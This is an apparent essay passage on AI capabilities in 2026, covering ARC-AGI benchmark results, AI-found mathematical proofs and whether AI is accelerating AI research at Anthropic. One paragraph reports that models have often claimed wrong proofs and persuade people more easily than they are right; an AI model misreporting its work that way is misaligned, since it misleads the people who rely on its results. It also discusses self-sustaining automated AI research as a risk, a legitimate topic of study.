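A language model that could only rearrange what people have already written would be useful for a good deal of office work, but it would not be human-level AI, because jobs change and research consists largely of unanswered questions. Most human inventions also combine known ideas in new ways, so an objection to language models has to be more specific than that they recombine ideas. The claim worth testing is that models can only produce things close to their training examples, and so fail when a problem requires a step nobody has written down.

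### Puzzles designed to be new

François Chollet's first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, uses puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few example grids paired with their answers, without instructions, and has to draw the answer for a new grid. In one published puzzle, the example grids show green outlines on a black background, and the answers fill the closed outlines with yellow but leave those with a gap empty. Adults recruited online solve roughly two-thirds of the harder public puzzles.

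GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved about three-quarters, which changed Chollet's mind about reasoning models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3's cheaper mode cost $27 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules or makes a rule depend on context. For example, the colour that fills an outline might depend on the outline's shape. People average about 60%, and at least two testers solved each puzzle, while the leading models at first scored below 5%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and the best scored 24%.

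ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. In one of them, tu93, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols, and has to discover what the controls do, how the guards behave and what the goal is. People can solve every game. When the test came out in the spring of 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. Half a year later, GPT-6 had a nearly perfect score. The table gives some of the 2026 scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

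| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
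| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of the September models scored 99.9% in a run that cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. At that rate, the same money would pay for over 1,000 completed games, far more than the test contains, so the model still costs much more per game than a person does.

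Astra also learned the games with less trial and error. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Chollet's remaining complaint was that reasoning models adapt less efficiently than people when they have to explore, which is no longer true in at least these games.

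Astra's score depended heavily on what it could remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a set-up that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. There, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none". So its trouble under standard conditions was mostly with keeping track of what it had worked out, which is close to Dwarkesh Patel's complaint from trying to make models useful to his show.

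The table also gives reason to be cautious about these scores. In July GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 but hardly any of ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small still shows the same pattern. If high ARC-AGI-2 scores had measured a general ability to cope with novelty, these models should have done better on ARC-AGI-3. Some of GPT-6's leap probably comes from the better memory set-up, though 62.7% would still be eight times GPT-5.6's score. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once they knew the format, which would make the games less new to the models. ARC Prize wrote in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games make the same demands as real-world tasks. After Astra's result, it stressed that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals, and it declined to call the model AGI.

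### The unit distance problem

Mathematics is a harder test of novelty, because the solution to a famous open problem cannot be in the training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős saw that a grid does better if one picks the unit cleverly. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, and it has about 8*n* pairs. Numbers with more such sums do better still, and the total grows like

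*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this weakness, and for nearly eighty years most experts agreed. The model proved them wrong by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin has shown that δ can be 0.014.

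Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). In outline, it goes like this:

1. The points of Erdős's grid are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Replace them with a richer number system that fits into the plane in *f* different ways, so that each number has *f* positions.
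2. Choose systems with larger and larger *f* in which an ordinary prime, such as 101, splits into many factors. Combining those factors in different ways produces a large supply of special numbers that lie exactly one unit from zero in all *f* positions.
3. Collect the numbers that stay within a fixed distance of some centre in all *f* positions, allowing fractions with one fixed denominator. There are at most *A*^*f* of them. Adding a special number to one of them moves it exactly one unit, which gives at least ½*B*^*f* pairs.
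4. Plot the collection using just one of the *f* positions. The pairs are still one unit apart, and no two numbers land on the same point.

The number of pairs is then at least half the number of points raised to the power log *B*/log *A*. If *B* is larger than *A*, that power exceeds 1 by the same amount however large *f* becomes. Systems with enough special numbers to make *B* larger than *A* are hard to find, but a theory from the 1960s by Golod and Shafarevich supplies them.

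Number theorists knew all these tools. The new step was to let the number system grow while the region stayed the same size. The natural approach is to keep one system and take more and more points from it. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's old total whichever system one picks, so anyone who tried it would have seen no sign that the choice of system mattered. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample himself and thought of letting the systems grow, but he found the idea "very scary" because such calculations are hard to keep track of and often fail.

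People trained the model, gave it the problem and checked its answer. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and Timothy Gowers writes that nobody intervened between setting this one and getting the answer. The model was not specialised for mathematics, and OpenAI had not given it software for searching through proof strategies. People later improved the argument; Sawin, for instance, noticed that one prime was enough where the model had used several.

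The model could not have found this result by trying out arrangements of points. Alon and colleagues calculate that the exponent in the simplified proof is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and no computer could detect so small an improvement in any set of points it could store. The model searched among ideas instead. Arul Shankar, who read its working, reports that it went quickly through constructions from many areas of mathematics, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial construction.

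How impressive is that? Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

because someone without the hints could try every string of *k* bits. Ten bits of hints would mean about a thousand attempts, and forty bits about a trillion. "Look for a counterexample" is a single bit, though an unusually valuable one here because nearly everybody believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints is fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found the counterexample if somebody had assembled them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to.

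On this evidence, the model's advantages were wide knowledge and a willingness to pursue an unpromising idea. It did more than repeat what people say, since the people it learned from mostly said the conjecture was true. But Gowers, who at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a proof would have seemed to need a major new idea. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could explain away as easier than expected.

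### From July to the Riemann hypothesis

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map that never sends two nearby points to the same place never sends any two points to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand.

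The counterexample was much harder to find than to check. For a map of this degree to qualify, 1,299 coefficients of another polynomial must all be zero, while the map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each. Brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map, according to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog, What's new. Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation within days, and *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) uses it to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two.

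OpenAI's September result shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. In a dispute over credit reported by Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the model's developers started with a valuable hint. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for a hundred years.

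The hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper horribly written, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the codes that researchers in her field normally use (messages quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Unlike the unit distance proof, this one centres on an object that an expert did not recognise, which is strong evidence against the claim that models stay close to their training examples.

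Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with *n* variables, needs time that grows like 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, and wrote that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Since both companies reported refutations by their AI systems, a lucky guess by one system would be a poor explanation.

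The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is roughly the claim that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from its expected value by much more than √*n*. In August an unreleased Claude model tried to prove it and failed, though Anthropic reported that the attempt had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had managed to work through the argument. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof he had found with Claude.

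He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof. They compiled its 17 million lines, used two separate tools to check that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

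Alpöge supplied a good deal of the direction. He came up with the plan to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding version of the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Gowers's terms, a person provided the first hints and the model found the rest, though nobody can yet judge how many hints there were. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but the draft of 22 November still relies on the Lean version to prove thirteen intermediate claims.

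The result also weakens a reasonable doubt about the earlier ones, that AI might have solved famous problems only because some of the thousands of open problems happened to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the sign of dangerously advanced AI.

### Where models still fail

Before 2026, the experiment sceptics cited most came from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The models also began to produce less reasoning as the puzzles became harder, and giving them the solution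 method didn't help.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was partly at fault. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767, more than the models had room to write out. When he asked for a program to print the moves, models wrote one that worked. Some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, and Apple's researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

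These objections don't explain every failure. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi needs only 1,023 moves, which would have fitted. One model could also do a 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed a river crossing that needed only 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi is all over the internet and the larger river puzzles are rare, so the Apple researchers suspected that familiarity explained the difference. That was good evidence about the models of early 2025, but it is little evidence about models that can write and run programs, let alone those that solved this autumn's problems.

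The closest thing to a repeat of the experiment in 2026 was the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in the spring. Models that did well on grid puzzles scored close to zero on its simple games, so the weakness remained even in much better models. Since September the leading models have not shown it on that test, but cheaper models from the same autumn still do.

Models' abilities are uneven in other ways too. Moshkovitz needed an AI's help to read the AI-written paper, because it scattered its main claims and cited irrelevant work. Mowshowitz, who follows new models closely, still finds them remarkably bad at writing. He also reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The forecast did not allow for the possibility that somebody might be asking because the proof already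 existed. Human forecasters also expected the proof to come years later, but a person might well have wondered why the question was being asked.

The published successes leave out the failures. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the May result, says the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood warns that models have often claimed proofs that were wrong, and that it is easier for them to convince people than to be right. Checking a proof by computer removes that danger. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that several AI results without Lean certificates had to be withdrawn, but none with one. Without such a check, a model's answer to an unfamiliar question may be less reliable than the famous proofs.

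### Which sceptical predictions survive

Gary Marcus and others predicted that language models would not soon produce important new mathematics, and they were wrong. The narrower prediction, that models would need much more practice than people in an unfamiliar environment, also failed on the best available test.

Some critics now make a different objection. De Toffoli and Duede argue in their philosophical essay *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight they can share, and that these proofs do not. This is mainly a disagreement about what mathematics is for, since the theorems are true either way. But explaining a result to colleagues is part of a mathematician's job, and a system that cannot do it well does not cover the full range of cognitive work. The geometric account of the Jacobian counterexample suggests that the insight can follow quickly,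 at least for short results.

Another objection is that AI has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) heard this from a fellow researcher less than a week after the proof, and treats it as a frantic moving of the goalposts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. The requirement is certainly too strict for human-level AI, because almost no mathematician has posed such a question either. Still, there is little evidence on whether AI can ask good questions. Lean can check an answer but not whether a question was worth asking, which may take decades to find out. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking questions and building theories soon, but the results of 2026 are nearly all answers to questions that people had chosen.

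### Search or general ability

Even if all these discoveries are genuine, they may be the product of a powerful search in a setting that suits it. Mathematics has exact rules, failed attempts waste only computing time, and a company can run thousands of agents until a checker accepts one of their proofs. Even ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and shows the result of each move immediately.

But search alone cannot explain much. A proof with 1,000 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, so a system has to reject nearly all of them without examining them. That takes something like a mathematician's judgement about which ideas are promising. The unit distance model also produced its proof in a single attempt, so it did not rely on a checker to pick a good attempt from thousands of bad ones. The models seem to have acquired judgement, but it is unclear whether they acquired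 it only in areas where exact marking made training easy.

Models' scores on the day a new kind of test is released would do much to settle whether they can handle what is new to them. The test's designers would have to keep its format secret until the models had finished training, so that no developer could prepare for it. Ordinary people would have to be able to do it without practice, its goals would have to be open-ended, and the model would get no score while it worked. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation in its next generation of benchmarks, which could serve this purpose. If existing models matched people on the day such a test came out, "search in a favourable setting" would no longer be a believable description of them. If they scored close to zero and caught up six months later, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, that would suggest that developers are still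 adding to what models can solve one kind of problem at a time.

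## Whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to matter by 2029

People chose most of the problems that AI solved in 2026, and AI companies most want it to help them build better AI. Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that this is a higher priority than making models that sell, according to a post quoted in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). If AI is already making AI research much faster, forecasts that assume the old pace put human-level AI too late.

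### How the loop works

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a model has to write code to test it, run the experiment on many chips and analyze the results. Models now do much of the coding and some of the analysis, so the researcher can test more ideas in a week. Some of those ideas improve the next model, which can take over more of the work, perhaps including choosing which ideas to test.

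*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour. More labour produces more research, unless researchers run short of chips for experiments. More research produces better models, though each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

A simple model puts a number on each stage. Suppose that every doubling in the quality of AI software multiplies research labour by 2^*a*, and that doubling the labour, with the same chips, multiplies research output by 2^*b*. Suppose also that each doubling in quality takes 2^*c* times as much research as the one before. With every doubling, the pace of progress then changes by a factor of

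2^(*a* × *b* − *c*)

Progress accelerates if *a* × *b* is greater than *c*. With the illustrative values *a* = 2, *b* = 0.55 and *c* = 1, the pace rises by 7% with each doubling. If a shortage of chips lowers *b* to 0.4, the pace falls by 13% with each doubling.

Companies also buy more chips and hire more people, so progress can speed up for years even if the loop couldn't sustain itself. An intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until machines are far more capable than people, needs *a* × *b* to stay above *c*, but human-level AI by 2029 may need only a few years of fast progress.

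### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from one company, Anthropic. METR published it on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people was at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

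METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In the main public measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows the yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29.

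Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR offers two explanations for why it was lower. Anthropic's early scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the speed-up isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, so AI's help by itself would give

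1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate

This mixes two periods, because the 1.9 is an average over a year and the 80% describes October 2026. The result also depends heavily on both inputs:

| Measured speed-up | If AI accounts for 80% | If AI accounts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but outsiders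 can't check that finding either.

There are some reasons to trust METR's November assessment. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research, was little evidence either way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Still, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it may not have minded much being told that it was speeding up.

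Anthropic's models can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". METR did not find that the models improve themselves unaided.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

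If training compute and better software contribute equally to progress, and training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Improving software takes both labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

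She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. That would help far more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a 12-fold speed-up of their own work in October, close to her estimate.

But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, as METR itself showed. In early 2025 it paid 16 experienced open-source programmers $150 an hour to work on their own projects, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average they overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, so they must have thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

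METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which started in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, and the method was becoming unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, at least not for the $50 an hour METR was now paying, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. METR therefore thinks the real gains were larger. The first trial's result is weak evidence about today's tools, but it is still a good reason not to take programmers' own estimates at face value.

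Speed is a poor measure of how much AI helps, because people use AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour with AI building a dashboard that would have taken two days, but might never have bothered with it otherwise. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI made people 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

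Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done, which is a big effect but well short of a twelvefold one.

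Tadepalli, who at first largely accepted METR's findings, now thinks the staff polls are implausible. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic could lose 91% of its experimental compute and still do as well as it would with all of that compute and no AI. By the same formula, if AI made them 12 times as fast, the company could lose about 95%. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would give up that much compute to keep using AI.

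OpenAI has asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of the compute or 40% of the staff. Losing 30% of compute cuts progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its previous rate, and researchers would have to be about 1.3 times as fast to make up for it. Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

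His comparison is a bit unfair, because the question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2, itself a capable model, already gave. OpenAI's researchers may also get less out of AI than Anthropic's do. The true figure is probably well above 1.3, but if it is three or four, AI can't explain most of what METR measured. Greenblatt was sceptical even of an earlier claim of four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a true fourfold speed-up is very unlikely when meetings and thinking are counted as well as coding.

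### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic must have increased experimental compute faster than before, since it would be foolish not to give researchers more chips when they suddenly have more ideas to test. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, which is a little over a quarter of the acceleration METR measured. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimates that allowing for such an increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

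AI would still be the indirect cause if it was the reason researchers got more chips. But Anthropic can move chips from customers or training to researchers only once, and then it has to buy more. A feedback loop that needs ever more hardware can't run faster than the hardware supply allows. Davidson takes the doubled pace as proof that extra labour can speed up research a good deal before chips become the limit, but it is weaker evidence for that if researchers were also getting more chips.

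The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may just have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025, and each company has sped up only once. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough at the time.

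This would also explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers, some of which had already sped up. Epoch AI likewise finds that progress has accelerated on three of four measures, and reasoning models seem to be the reason. METR could reply that the two explanations apply to different periods. A new training method should speed up progress only until the easy gains run out, but Anthropic's progress hasn't slowed, perhaps because AI's help has grown. The public data can't settle this, since steady progress would look the same either way.

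Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's public models, which were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic six months ago, are now roughly level with them. If having better internal models to help with research determined who progresses fastest, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. But he admits that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, and public models are a poor guide here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models can be read as showing a single jump, and that the faster pace is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

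### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend more than any others on AI speeding up AI research. After publishing *AI 2027*, the group moved its dates later, then moved them earlier three times in 2026.

It forecasts several milestones. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is the equivalent for research, and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The table combines the group's updates, including *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The dates are medians, except in the first row.

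| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coder, in the scenario | 2027 | 2027 | |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In August, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later, he thought the harder milestone would likely arrive within 14 months. The authors also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. Its arrival by then would meet the cognitive-work definition of AGI two years before Kurzweil's date.

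Their model first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and then simulates how automation speeds up the research that follows. Until August it got the first estimate from METR's time horizons. The authors disliked having to guess which horizon would be long enough, so they added two other methods, one of which uses AI companies' revenue. They prefer the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version needs only three inputs: today's uplift *u*, the uplift *U* at which human programmers become dispensable, and the number of months *d* in which *u* − 1 doubles. The time remaining is

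*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)] months

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo used *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Lowering the starting uplift *u* to 1.3 or raising the doubling time *d* to seven months moves the date only to February 2029. Making both changes moves it to February 2030.

The doubling time matters most, and it comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo rightly argues that constant exaggeration matters little because it cancels out of the growth rate, but people may exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic. Respondents to METR's survey thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, so the gain above 1 doubled about every seven months. They expected the multiplier to reach only 2.5 by March 2027, and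 at that slower rate the formula gives late 2033.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods for their November forecast. The simplest extends the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gives a SAR in July or September 2027 without any further acceleration. Extending the staff's reports of uplift gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of the full model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median was February 2027.

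These methods agree fairly well, but most use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so if the 1.7 figure is wrong, several of them are wrong too. One forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. Suppose METR was six times as likely to report what it did if the true figure was at least 1.7 than if it was lower. That would raise a 4% chance to 20%, a large increase but still too low to base a forecast on. The model's developers instead decided that it had been wrong, though they haven't settled on why. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz.

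The forecast depends heavily on how the model is built. For example, in February, before most of this evidence was available, Kwa simplified the model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

### Whether the loop can keep itself going

In September, Naam estimated that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment came out six weeks later, and progress seems to have sped up, at least at Anthropic.

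That doesn't refute his main claim. In the simple model, the strength of the loop is *r* = *a* × *b*/*c*, and the loop sustains itself once *r* reaches 1. Below that, it multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − *r*). If Naam's estimate means that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, AI should make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's figures imply a larger speed-up, but a steady speed-up of 1.7 times needs an *r* of only about 0.4, well short of an explosion. If AI's contribution is still growing, *r* could be higher. Davidson concludes that the assessment makes early automation of AI research much more likely, but an explosion only moderately more likely.

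Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast even without an intelligence explosion, and human-level AI by 2029 doesn't depend on one. The table shows how much progress 2027, 2028 and 2029 would bring, measured in years at Anthropic's pace before October 2025. The last column shows when an AI that was six such years away at the start of 2027 would arrive.

| Pace from 2027 | Progress by the end of 2029 | Six years' progress complete |
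|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old rate | 3 years | End of 2032 |
| 1.4 times the old rate | 4.2 years | Spring 2031 |
| Stays at 1.9 times | 5.7 years | Early 2030 |
| Multiplies by 1.9 again each year | 23 years | During 2028 |

Even with no further acceleration, the pace that METR measured would bring such an AI almost three years earlier. But a forecaster can't add this speedup to every trend, because METR's latest estimate, that time horizons double every 3.6 months, already includes whatever help AI was giving in 2026. The doubling would get faster only if that help kept growing. Anthropic's index also consists mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable results, so six years of progress on it may mean much less progress on the rest of an office worker's job.

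## Whether success on checkable tasks extends to the rest of human work

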